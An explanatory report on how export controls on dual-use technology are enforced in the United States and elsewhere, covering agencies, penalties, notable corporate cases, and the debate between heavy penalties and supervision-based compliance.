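# Enforcing export controls on sensitive technology: prosecutions, compliance failures and whether firms are deterred

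## How export controls are enforced: laws, agencies and penalties

Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or require a government licence to do so. Much of what they cover is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A machine tool that cuts car parts can also cut missile parts, and software for designing phone chips can also be used to design processors for a weapons laboratory's supercomputer.

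The United States passed its first comprehensive peacetime law on dual-use exports in 1949, as a temporary measure (Bartlett and Poling, 2015, *Defending the "Higher Walls"*). Under the current statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department runs separate rules for weapons. An arms maker may export nothing without permission, whereas the maker of a dual-use item may generally export it unless the EAR requires a licence (Bartlett and Poling, 2015). The dual-use exporter therefore has to work out for itself whether it needs a licence, and it can break the law by getting the answer wrong.

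### Items, buyers and uses

BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, which describes goods, software and technology by their technical characteristics. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends largely on the destination. A firm may need a licence to send a machine to China but not to Germany.

An export can also require a licence because of who the buyer is, even if the product is ordinary. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government regards as a threat to national security or foreign policy, and BIS usually refuses licences for exports to them. According to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026), BIS settled with a Californian manufacturer in April 2026 over about $400,000 worth of polyvinyl alcohol brushes that two Chinese companies on the Entity List had bought through distributors. A separate Military End-User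 List names organisations whose work supports foreign armed forces.

A company can evade a list by trading under a new name, and some have done so by forming affiliates, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS tried to prevent this in September 2025 by extending both lists to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended the change that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027.

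Finally, the EAR's "catch-all" provisions require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items when the exporter knows they will serve a forbidden end use, such as a nuclear weapons or missile programme. For advanced AI chips, the tests overlap. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even when the company takes delivery in a third country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

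### One sale, from order to resale

Suppose a California firm that makes vacuum pumps for chip factories receives an order from a distributor in Malaysia. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the firm's obligations depend on five things: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

The firm first classifies the pump by matching its specifications against the Commerce Control List. A mistake here can turn every later shipment of the product into a violation. The firm then checks the distributor, and any final customer it knows of, against the government's lists. The Consolidated Screening List, which BIS's *Enforcement* page offers for download, combines the Commerce, State and Treasury departments' lists in one file. Screening software will miss a front company that nobody has listed yet, so the firm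 also has to examine the order itself for red flags, which are signs that oblige the seller to inquire further. Examples include a distributor with no business history or a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

If the sale needs a licence, the firm applies to BIS, which consults other departments. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the review must also consider the effect on the American defence industry and any foreign ownership of the recipient. A licence requirement can amount to a ban or to a set of conditions. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* counts only 16 new licences received by companies on the Entity List between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. In January 2026, however, BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China case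 by case, provided the Chinese buyer screens its customers and an independent laboratory in the United States tests the product.

Making a false statement in an application is a violation. So is failing to report a later change, because the section of the U.S. Code headed *Penalties* treats every statement to the Commerce Department as continuing in effect. If the Californian firm learns a month later that the pumps are bound for a different factory, it must tell the department at once. The firm can also break the law by shipping the goods without the licence, describing them falsely in the export documents, or failing to keep the required records after shipment.

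Once the pumps reach Malaysia, the distributor has its own obligations. Selling them to a buyer in China is a re-export, an export from one foreign country to another, and may need an American licence just as a direct sale would. Passing them to a different user inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer, which may also need a licence. If either transaction is unlawful, the distributor is liable. The Californian firm may be liable too if it helped bring about the resale or sold the pumps knowing it would happen.

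### How US rules follow the goods abroad

Two cases show how this works for companies that operate in several countries. Applied Materials, a large American maker of chip-making equipment, had been selling a Chinese company ion implanters, which drive charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. BIS put the customer on the Entity List in 2020. In 2021 and 2022, Applied Materials shipped implanters without a licence to its own subsidiary in South Korea for assembly and then on to the customer. The shipments required a licence even though they went through Korea. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the goods were worth about $126 million, and the company agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million. In the second case, which BIS's head of enforcement cited to Congress, Exyte Management paid $1.5 million for failing to prevent in-country transfers to companies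 on the Entity List (David Peters, in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026)).

American jurisdiction also extends to goods that have never been in the United States. A foreign product falls under the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually a quarter. The foreign direct product rule can cover items made abroad with no American parts at all. It applies to certain items made with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology, when they are going to particular countries or buyers. ChinaTechNews' *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) traces the rule to 1959 and describes it as a rarely used Cold War provision until May 2020, when BIS applied it to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Versions aimed at Russia and at China's advanced chip industry followed in 2022.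 Since nearly every chip factory uses some American tools, the rule lets Washington restrict chips that Taiwanese or Korean firms make and sell in Asia.

BIS took the position in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network is not an export, so a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in a foreign data centre that it could not lawfully have bought. An interim rule of November 16, 2026 narrows that position. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that an exporter will need a licence for advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre supplying more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million in the regulatory unit of processing performance, or roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.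 The licence requirement still applies to the physical chips, and whether an exporter must meet it depends on what counts as knowledge.

### Administrative and criminal cases

The government can pursue a violation administratively, criminally or both at once. In an administrative case, BIS brings the charge, and the company is entitled to notice and a hearing before the agency imposes a penalty. In practice, the large cases end in settlements. The U.S. Code allows a civil penalty for "each violation" and does not generally require intent, so a firm that ships a controlled item without a required licence is liable even if it believed it didn't need one. Intent and carelessness do affect the size of the penalty.

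The statute reserves criminal punishment for a person who "willfully" commits, attempts or conspires to commit a violation, or who aids one. Courts generally take "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Prosecutors must prove this beyond a reasonable doubt.

The case of Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, illustrates the difference between the two standards. From 2020 to 2024 Bosch sold Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software, which needed a licence under the foreign direct product rule. Its compliance staff had misread the rule as covering only physical goods. Bosch maintained that the mistakes were unintentional, and in June 2026 the Justice Department declined to prosecute but required the company to give up profits. BIS still imposed a penalty of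 $36.2 million, half the value of the sales. That was well below the maximum, and Bosch had reported itself, which usually earns a reduction.

### What counts as knowledge

Several parts of the EAR apply only to someone who knows a particular fact, for instance that the buyer will use the item in a missile or that an item in hand has already been the subject of a violation. The EAR defines knowledge to include both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true or will become so. Officials can infer such awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them, so a firm cannot protect itself by never asking. According to a post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, the wording has been in the regulations since 1996 and matches the American law on foreign bribery, where it covers companies that pay an agent and avoid learning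 what the agent does with the money.

The standard has limits that favour the exporter. Under BIS's guidance, a seller may rely on what the customer says without verifying it, provided no red flag appears and no specific rule demands more. Once a red flag appears, the seller must inquire, reassess, and then either satisfy itself that there is an innocent explanation or stop and consult the agency. BIS's examples of red flags include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers and a customer who declines the installation that normally comes with the machine. BIS also warns against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. Such a policy does not protect the firm and would usually count against it when BIS sets the penalty.

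What one employee knows may also count as the firm's knowledge, and the case of Cadence Design Systems suggests how broadly BIS will apply this principle. In 2015 BIS placed China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, but Cadence, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, kept dealing with Central South CAD Center, an alias for the university. Brent Carlson, the founder of Red Flags Rising Solutions, describes the evidence on the NYU blog. The customer's address closely matched one on the university's campus. Local employees sometimes wrote the customer's acronym beside the university's name in Chinese characters, technical staff installed equipment at the university's premises, and finance staff could find no internet presence or credit history for the customer.

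Cadence had a single export control officer for much of the period, and BIS did not allege that its compliance staff knew any of this. Instead, the agency combined what employees in the sales, finance, engineering and legal departments knew. A 2019 letter in which the customer gave assurances about the end use and end users did not protect Cadence. Carlson describes the settlement, with some justification, as an escalation in BIS's use of the "high probability" wording. He also notes that the doctrine lets the authorities combine different employees' knowledge to establish what a company knew, but does not let them establish intent in the same way, so wilfulness is harder to prove against a large organisation than knowledge. It is still possible, since Cadence pleaded guilty in the parallel criminal case and admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology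 to forbidden recipients.

### Fines, prison and denial orders

Each criminal violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A convicted person also forfeits property used in the offence, the exported items and the gross proceeds. For a large company, the forfeiture is likely to matter much more than the fine.

The maximum administrative penalty is a fixed sum per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The statute sets the fixed sum at $300,000, and other legislation adjusts it for inflation every January. BIS's *Penalties* page lists it as $374,474 as of January 15, 2025. That figure still applies because the government shutdown of autumn 2025 kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October price data needed for the next adjustment, and Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments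 for 2026*, told agencies to keep the old amounts. The eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* (2026) showed the same figure in August 2026.

The maximum penalty for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Above a transaction value of about $187,000, twice the value is greater, so the maximum rises with the size of the sale. The $252 million penalty for Applied Materials, set on this basis, was the most that BIS could impose. Below that value the fixed sum applies, and it can far exceed what the seller earned. The brush manufacturer's 18 violations averaged about $22,000 each. BIS imposed a penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the manufacturer's total sales to the two companies, but suspended payment.

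Peters told Congress in February 2026 that these maximums were too low to deter, and contrasted them with about $1.2 million per violation under the arms export rules. A bill from Congressman Keith Self would raise the fixed sum to that level and the multiple from two to four, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that legislation to increase the fines was still pending in September 2026.

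BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in any way in transactions subject to the EAR. Other businesses may not join the denied party in such transactions. For a manufacturer that depends on American components or software, a broad denial order could be worse than any fine. After a conviction for an export offence, or for certain related crimes such as smuggling and espionage, the Commerce Department can deny export privileges for up to ten years and extend the denial to companies connected with the convicted person.

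Temporary denial orders work faster because BIS issues them without first hearing the other side. They are used to stop a violation that is imminent or under way. They last up to 180 days, and BIS can renew them, for up to a year at a time if it sees a pattern of repeated violations.

Most of the agency's responses are much milder. In fiscal year 2025, BIS sent 455 warning letters. It completed 53 administrative enforcement actions and issued 29 denial orders, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions, according to Mondaq's summary.

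### Who investigates and who prosecutes

BIS is unusual among licensing agencies in having its own criminal investigators, who can issue subpoenas, carry firearms, make arrests and run undercover operations. The force is small for its task. Congress gave the enforcement arm $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and Peters himself described its resources as "spread thin". Homeland Security Investigations, the main investigative branch of the Department of Homeland Security, investigates smuggling of all kinds and worked with BIS on the Applied Materials case. The FBI mainly joins cases involving espionage or a foreign government's procurement network. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, which it does through its National Security Division and the local US attorneys, who have recently charged people in Texas and Florida with smuggling AI chips.

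The division of labour has critics. The Obama administration proposed moving the Commerce Department's investigators to Homeland Security. Bartlett and Poling, one of them a former export control prosecutor, argued that enforcement agents should sit beside the licensing officers who understand the rules. They also found it anomalous that weapons, the most sensitive items, fall under the State Department, which has weaker enforcement powers and has traditionally concentrated on helping companies comply. The 2018 statute kept the investigators at Commerce and wrote their powers into permanent law.

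In the United Kingdom, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) investigates suspected export control offences and the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether to prosecute. The Customs and Excise Management Act 1979 contains a lesser offence that requires no proof of intent and a more serious one for knowingly evading a control. HMRC can also offer a company a "compound penalty", a payment that settles the matter without a trial.

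Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issues licences under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and can ban a violator from exporting for up to three years, while the police and public prosecutors handle criminal cases. In their best-known recent case, the Tokyo police arrested three men from Ohkawara Kakohki, a maker of industrial spray dryers, in 2020 over unlicensed exports to China. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year amid doubt that the machines met the technical definition in the control list, and in 2025 the Tokyo High Court held that the investigation had been unlawful. Under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, exporting strategic high-technology goods to a restricted area without a licence is a crime, while for other destinations the authorities mostly rely on fines and suspending the right to trade.

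### Established firms and brokers

The government can collect fines from Applied Materials and Bosch because they have money and, with factories, shareholders and long-term customers, cannot easily disappear. A denial order also threatens the rest of their business. They make many thousands of lawful sales for each unlawful one, and their violations often involve a misread rule or information that didn't reach the right employee. Such conduct may not be wilful, so BIS often handles it administratively.

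Fines and denial orders have little force against a broker who buys controlled goods to resell them to a forbidden customer. The broker may operate through a shell company with little more than a name and a bank account, so a fine may go unpaid, and the owner can get around a denial order by registering another company the following week. Wilfulness is easier to show because the broker's whole business is evasion. Prison and the seizure of goods and money are stronger penalties, but they work only if the authorities can reach the broker, and many brokers live in countries that will not extradite them.

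The distinction is not always clear, since distributors can fall on either side of it. Diversion, which means moving an item from its declared buyer to a forbidden one, often needs both a reputable seller and a disreputable buyer, as in the Cadence case. The distinction still matters for any claim about deterrence, because a large fine might persuade chip-equipment makers in California to hire more compliance staff but have no effect on a trader in a third country who never meant to obey, except perhaps to raise the price of the next shipment.

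## The case for severe and visible punishment

Many officials who run American export controls believe that firms break the rules because doing so is profitable, and that larger and better publicised penalties would stop them. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that too many businesses had viewed export controls as "a cost of doing business". The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning behind this view in 1968, when he treated offenders as people who weigh the expected gain from a crime against the severity and likelihood of punishment.

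### What an illegal sale is worth

Suppose a firm can make an illegal sale worth V at a profit margin of m, earning mV. If BIS finds out and imposes the maximum penalty, the firm pays 2V. If the probability of that is p, the firm's expected gain is mV − 2pV, which is positive only if p is below m/2. On a $1 million sale at a 40% margin, the firm earns $400,000 and risks a $2 million penalty, so it profits on average if the chance of the penalty is below 20%. At a 10% margin, the threshold is 5%. Because the maximum penalty depends on the price of the goods, it deters least where margins are highest, as they often are for software and advanced chips.

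Small sales are less tempting because the fixed maximum penalty of $374,474 applies to them. At a 40% margin, the brush manufacturer's average sale of $22,000 earns $8,800, so a chance of just over 2% of paying the full penalty makes the expected penalty larger than the profit.

Penalties below the maximum leave far more room for profit. Bosch paid half the value of its illegal sales and also gave up its profit on them. A firm with a 40% margin that faced only a payment of that size would profit on average unless its chance of being penalized exceeded 80%. If it also had to give up its profit, the threshold would be about 44%. Bosch had reported itself, so a firm that hid its sales should expect a harsher penalty.

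A firm can also lose much more than the fine. If its other losses are L, the sale is profitable only if mV is greater than p(2V + L). If a denial order would cost the firm in the example $8 million in lawful business, it risks $10 million in all, and the threshold for p drops from 20% to 4%. But the denial orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 all followed criminal convictions, so a company that expects to settle an administrative case has less reason to fear a denial order.

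Prison affects incentives differently because it punishes the person who makes the decision. A sales manager might earn a $10,000 commission on a sale that brings the firm $400,000, and few people would risk several years in prison for that. But sentences vary a good deal. In the annual report's cases, one man received 33 months over a precision grinding machine bound for Russia, and another received probation over toxins and chemicals bound for China. Prosecutors must also prove wilfulness, so the chance of prison is lower than the chance of detection.

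Lost reputation is the hardest item to price. On the NYU blog, Carlson and Huneke add the costs of investigations, remediation and shareholder lawsuits to the fine. There may also be political consequences. At a nationally televised hearing in December 2026, senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the company's compliance with export controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on the same day the committee's chairman cleared the way for tougher limits on AI chip sales to China.

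In Becker's calculation, doubling the penalty deters a firm as much as doubling the chance of a penalty. Doubling the penalty costs the government far less, because catching twice as many violators takes more investigators, prosecutors and court time, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. A government that wants to deter violations cheaply should therefore catch a few offenders and fine them heavily.

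### Fishing and whale hunting

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces economic sanctions, made roughly this change in the late 2000s. *Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales* (Early and Preble, 2020) examines OFAC's enforcement from 2003 to 2018. Under President George W. Bush, the agency brought many cases and imposed small fines, a strategy the paper calls "fishing". It switched to "whale hunting" under President Obama, with fewer cases and very large fines.

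Bryan Early reports in CNAS's *Deterrence and Disclosure* (2019) that OFAC took 153 enforcement actions against companies in 2003 and only 7 in 2018, while the average penalty rose from $22,858 to $8,231,676. Multiplying the number of actions by the average penalty gives a total of about $3.5 million in 2003 and about $58 million in 2018, even though the number of cases fell by 95%.

Congress made larger penalties possible in 2007, when it raised the maximum civil penalty from $50,000 per violation to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, according to the law firm Foley. The increase covered dual-use exports as well as sanctions, and BIS still uses the same formula. OFAC had also shifted its focus from Cuba to Iran. Portela (2021), in *Article Review 147*, writes that it stopped pursuing small firms that traded with Cuba and turned to international banks,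 which it could fine for many violations at once. Foreign firms accounted for 4% of its enforcement actions under Bush, 19% under Obama and 43% in the first years under Trump. Portela writes that OFAC now "instils fear" in private firms abroad as well as in the United States, which it did not do fifteen years earlier.

Early argues that the large cases made companies aware of their obligations, led them to invest in compliance and discouraged deliberate violations. A few large cases might do this better than many small ones because managers cannot look up their firm's chance of a penalty and have to guess. In the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily recall an example, a habit they named the availability heuristic. A bank's compliance director will remember that BNP Paribas paid billions of dollars in 2014 but may never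 have heard of any of the 153 cases from 2003. One huge fine could therefore raise managers' estimates of p across a whole industry, even while the agency brings fewer cases. Whale hunting relies mainly on what criminologists call general deterrence, the effect of a punishment on others, rather than specific deterrence, its effect on the one punished.

The evidence for that bet is weaker than the figures suggest. Early and Preble explain how and why OFAC's strategy changed, but a fall in enforcement actions does not show that violations fell. Portela, who admires the article, says the most urgent need is for research on the incentives that enforcement strategies create for private firms.

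### How BIS adopted the idea

BIS moved in the same direction in 2022 under Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement. In a speech that May, he said penalties "must be high enough to both punish and deter", as quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures to Incentivize Export Compliance Under Consideration*. He also objected to settlements in which a company neither admitted nor denied the charges. These settlements included no statement of facts, so other companies could not learn from them, and he thought that giving the settling companies a large discount weakened the message.

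The next month BIS ended those settlements and announced much higher penalties for cases it judged "egregious". It also began publishing its charges when it filed them instead of after the case ended. For less serious violations, it offered settlements with no fine if the company admitted its conduct and committed to better compliance, according to the same law firm's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance*. Like OFAC, BIS was saving its fines for the worst cases and making sure other companies heard about them.

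Axelrod, in *The New Era of Export Enforcement*, hoped export enforcement would change how companies behaved, as foreign bribery enforcement had. In 2008 the German company Siemens agreed to $450 million in American criminal fines for paying bribes abroad, and large companies began to treat the bribery law as a threat to the whole business. Axelrod's equivalent was the case against Seagate, which makes hard disk drives. After the foreign direct product rule cut off the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, Seagate's two competitors publicly stopped selling to it. Seagate carried on, signed a three-year agreement as Huawei's "strategic supplier" and became its only source of drives. In April 2023 BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate, the largest standalone administrative penalty in the agency's history.

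Axelrod stressed that the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. By Becker's reasoning, a firm facing a fine of twice its profit will still expect to gain from the sales if it puts its chance of a penalty below one half. Seagate had announced that it would keep selling to Huawei, but a firm that sold in secret could easily believe its chance of being penalized was less than even.

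The second Trump administration kept the emphasis on large penalties. In March 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "dramatic increase in enforcement and fines" at BIS's annual conference, according to Global Relay's *Lutnick promises tougher export-control regime as BIS offers compliance tips*. Peters, who now holds Axelrod's post, told Congress in February 2026 that BIS had been focusing on the areas most likely to "maximize deterrence". He argued that higher maximum penalties would both punish violators and give companies a reason to invest in compliance.

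Congressman Self's bill to raise the maximums has support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 44 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). The Office of Senator John Kennedy's *Kennedy, Kim introduce bipartisan bill to strengthen penalties for illegal exports* announces a matching Senate bill from Kennedy, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat. A maximum of four times the value would lower the threshold from 20% to 10% for the $1 million sale and to below 1% for the $22,000 sale. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defence bill, but the penalty increase is not among the three that Eastland lists.

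### What the totals measure

BIS imposed about $16 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2024 and about $324 million in 2025, according to its annual report. Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million.

One or two cases can dominate such totals. Cadence accounted for $95 million of the civil penalties in 2025, and the remaining $13 million or so was close to the total for 2024. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports more than $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of the 2026 fiscal year, nearly all of it from the Applied Materials settlement. Starting the comparison in 2024 also makes the increase look larger. Kessler called the penalties before the Trump administration "anemic", which is fair for 2024, but Seagate's penalty in 2023 was nearly as large as the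 total BIS imposed in 2025.

BIS investigations led to 2,668 months of imprisonment in fiscal year 2025, but many of the cases had little to do with sensitive technology. The annual report includes people who smuggled guns to Mexico or filed false papers for stolen cars, and one 192-month sentence followed convictions for cocaine trafficking and money laundering in a scheme that involved exported aircraft. Indictments are probably a better guide to a violator's risk. They rose from 112 to 162 (45%), while the dollar total rose about twentyfold.

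None of this is a problem for those who want enforcement to focus on a few very large cases. But it means the jump in the total is evidence of a change in policy, not yet of a change in exporters' behavior.

### When detection is unlikely

The main objection is that a severe penalty deters little if nobody expects to receive it. A firm that has a 40% margin and puts its chance of a penalty at 1% would be deterred only by a loss of at least 40 times the sale's value. The current maximum penalty is twice the value, and the pending bill would raise it to four times. Becker himself noted that people with experience of the courts commonly believe offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, and later research on ordinary crime has tended to support that belief.

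BIS's own leaders supply some of the evidence for the objection. Peters told Congress that violators "exploit our limited numbers" by diverting more goods and using more complex networks to hide the diversion. Kessler said his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

A fine is also limited by what the offender can pay. Mondaq's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* explains that BIS suspended the penalty on Coastal, the brush manufacturer, because the company had limited means. BIS will waive the penalty if Coastal commits no violations for a year and completes training and an audit. Raising the maximum fine would not affect a company in that position. Coastal also told BIS that it had not known it needed a licence, according to KPMG, and a firm that does not know it is breaking the law does not weigh the profit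 against the risk.

Supporters of severe penalties reply that large fines make detection more likely. Early bases this argument on voluntary self-disclosure, in which a firm reports its own violation in return for a lower penalty. The more a firm fears the full penalty, the more reason it has to come forward. When firms report their honest mistakes, investigators can spend more time on deliberate violations. These tend to bring larger penalties, which encourage more firms to disclose.

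The argument works better for minor violations than for serious ones. Suppose disclosure halves the fine. A firm that reports itself then pays half the fine for certain, while a firm that stays silent pays all of it with probability p. Silence is cheaper on average whenever p is below one half, however large the fine, because a larger fine raises both costs in proportion. If BIS instead charges a disclosing firm nothing, the firm pays only for lawyers and for fixing the problem, and a larger fine for concealment can easily outweigh those costs. In April 2023 Axelrod tried to widen the gap between the penalties for silence and disclosure in serious cases by treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as grounds for a higher penalty. He also offered companies credit in any future case of their own if their tip to BIS about someone else led to an enforcement action.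 This could raise p without any new agents, since a firm that has given up sales to Huawei has a strong reason to watch a competitor that has not.

Kessler and Peters are in effect asking for a higher probability of punishment, p, as well as higher fines. Kessler asked Congress to raise the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. Peters wants the time limit for bringing cases extended from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The extension would give investigators more time to untangle networks of shell companies.

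They argue for the money partly on the grounds that enforcement pays for itself. Peters reported that in fiscal year 2025 his office generated $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures, about three times its budget. Lutnick has told Congress that each agent brings in three to ten times their cost in fines every year. This revenue may be a good reason to fund the agency, but it is a poor measure of deterrence, because exporters who obeyed the law would pay nothing.

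In his account of whale hunting, Early argued that OFAC's large fines worked together with its efforts to teach companies the rules, since outreach reduces the accidental violations that no fine can deter. BIS has been slower to adopt the outreach than the fines. CSIS found in September 2026 that BIS penalties were rising while government training and outreach had slowed.

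## The case for supervision, assistance and self-disclosure

Raising the fine will not make a firm apply for a licence it doesn't know it needs. Advocates of supervision and assistance believe that most violations by established companies happen because the rules are hard to follow, the firm's procedures are weak, and somebody ships the goods without realizing that a rule applies. If they are right, teaching firms the rules, checking their procedures and being lenient with those that report their own mistakes would prevent more violations than higher fines would.

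Some of the best evidence for this comes from BIS. Its guidance on settling administrative cases, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, describes many apparent violations as isolated events, good-faith misreadings or simple carelessness.

Several cases from 2026 fit the description. Most of the chip cases early in the year involved sales to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip foundry, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2020. Fisher-Owens, a trade lawyer interviewed by Kharon, attributed some of the violations to "ignorance of the law" and others to confusion about how far American jurisdiction extends. Coastal, the brush manufacturer, had no formal export compliance procedures. Its brushes were classified as EAR99, meaning they fall under the EAR but are not on the Commerce Control List. Firms can send EAR99 items to most customers without a licence,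 so a small manufacturer can export for years before it needs one.

Suppose four out of five violations are accidental. A penalty that deterred half of the deliberate ones would reduce the total by 10%, while training that prevented half of the accidental ones would reduce it by 40%. Deliberate violations may do more harm, though, so the totals alone aren't enough to decide where the government should put its effort.

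Nobody knows the true proportion. A company negotiating a settlement has good reason to plead ignorance, since admitting wilfulness would expose it to prosecution. It can also be hard to separate the profit motive from confusion about the rules. In September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials that it needed a licence to sell certain items to SMIC. According to Kharon, the company worried that waiting for licences could put $1 billion a year at risk, so it moved part of the assembly to Korea. It wrongly believed that a product "substantially transformed" abroad no longer fell under the EAR, an idea that comes from customs law.

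A firm that wrongly turns down a lawful sale breaks no rule, so these mistakes never appear in the enforcement record. The record alone therefore can't establish that firms misread the rules when it is profitable to do so.

### Responsive regulation

Criminologists call the strategy of trying persuasion first "responsive regulation". Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, set it out in a 1992 book of that name. They pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases are handled, the regulator explains the rule and asks the firm to fix the problem. If the firm does not, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, then a prosecution, and at the top it takes away the firm's right to do business. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

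Advice costs less than prosecution, so a regulator that starts with advice can save its investigators for the firms that ignore it. Firms may also be more willing to disclose honest mistakes and ask for help if they don't expect to be punished. But the regulator still needs the threat of tougher enforcement, because a firm that knew it would never face any could agree to everything and keep making illegal sales.

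Ayres and Braithwaite drew on tit for tat, a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats, then retaliates, then forgives. A firm that deals with a trusting regulator only once does best by cheating, but if the two will deal with each other for years, cheating can cost more than it earns. Suppose a firm can make $400,000 by cheating, but a regulator that notices will impose inspections and delays that cost the firm $200,000 a year for ten years. The firm then does better to cooperate if the chance of being noticed is above 20%.

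Responsive regulation depends on detection, just as large fines do. A factory inspector can walk around the plant and see whether the firm has fixed a machine guard. BIS has a harder job, because when an exporter decides that a sale needs no licence, BIS gets no application to review.

BIS's possible responses form a similar ladder. The mildest is a no-action letter, followed by a warning letter. If a violation deserves more than a warning but caused no serious harm, BIS can settle without a fine and impose a suspended denial order, which takes effect only if the firm fails to carry out training or other improvements. The more severe responses are fines, active denial orders and referral to the Justice Department. BIS mostly uses the milder responses, sending warning letters far more often than it brings cases.

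BIS bases its response mainly on the nature of the violation, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite would base it mainly on how the firm behaves once the problem comes to light. A company can receive a seven-figure penalty without first getting a warning letter, although BIS's guidance does count past warnings against a firm and corrective action in its favour.

Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) comments on a review that found a mixture of inspection, education and punishment more effective against corporate crime than any one of them alone. He treats how best to combine them as a question for further research.

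### What a compliance programme would catch

Persuasion has to change how the firm works. In export control, that usually means an internal compliance programme, which is the firm's own procedures for classifying products, screening customers, stopping doubtful sales and checking its work.

A compliance programme starts with senior managers, who have to give somebody responsibility for exports, pay for the staff and back them when they hold up an order. The other procedures rarely work without this support. Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, agreed in October 2026 to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations. According to The Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026), Lambda had no written procedures, no trained staff and nobody in charge of compliance, which BIS treated as an aggravating factor.

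Classification identifies products that need a licence because of what they are. Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company that makes equipment for producing drink cans, sent about $265,000 of parts to Russia between 2023 and 2025. The parts were EAR99, but Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items* explains that BIS also restricts many industrial goods bound for Russia by customs tariff code. If the company had checked the codes, it could have stopped the first shipment.

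Screening identifies customers whose names appear on a government list. It did not help Container Manufacturing, whose periodic searches apparently found no match for the Russian buyer. Firms must also keep screening after a sale. Lambda's automatic software updates remained available to an existing customer after BIS had added that customer to the Entity List, which a search on the day of the original order would not have shown.

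A firm also needs a way to escalate red flags to someone who can stop a sale. In December 2024, Container Manufacturing's bank declined to process payments connected with the Russian customer. The company asked the bank and an outside lawyer about it but did not suspend sales while it waited for an answer. The next month it asked the customer whether it would reissue its orders in a partner's name, and copied in an executive and the company's controller. BIS imposed a $1 million penalty, nearly four times the value of the goods.

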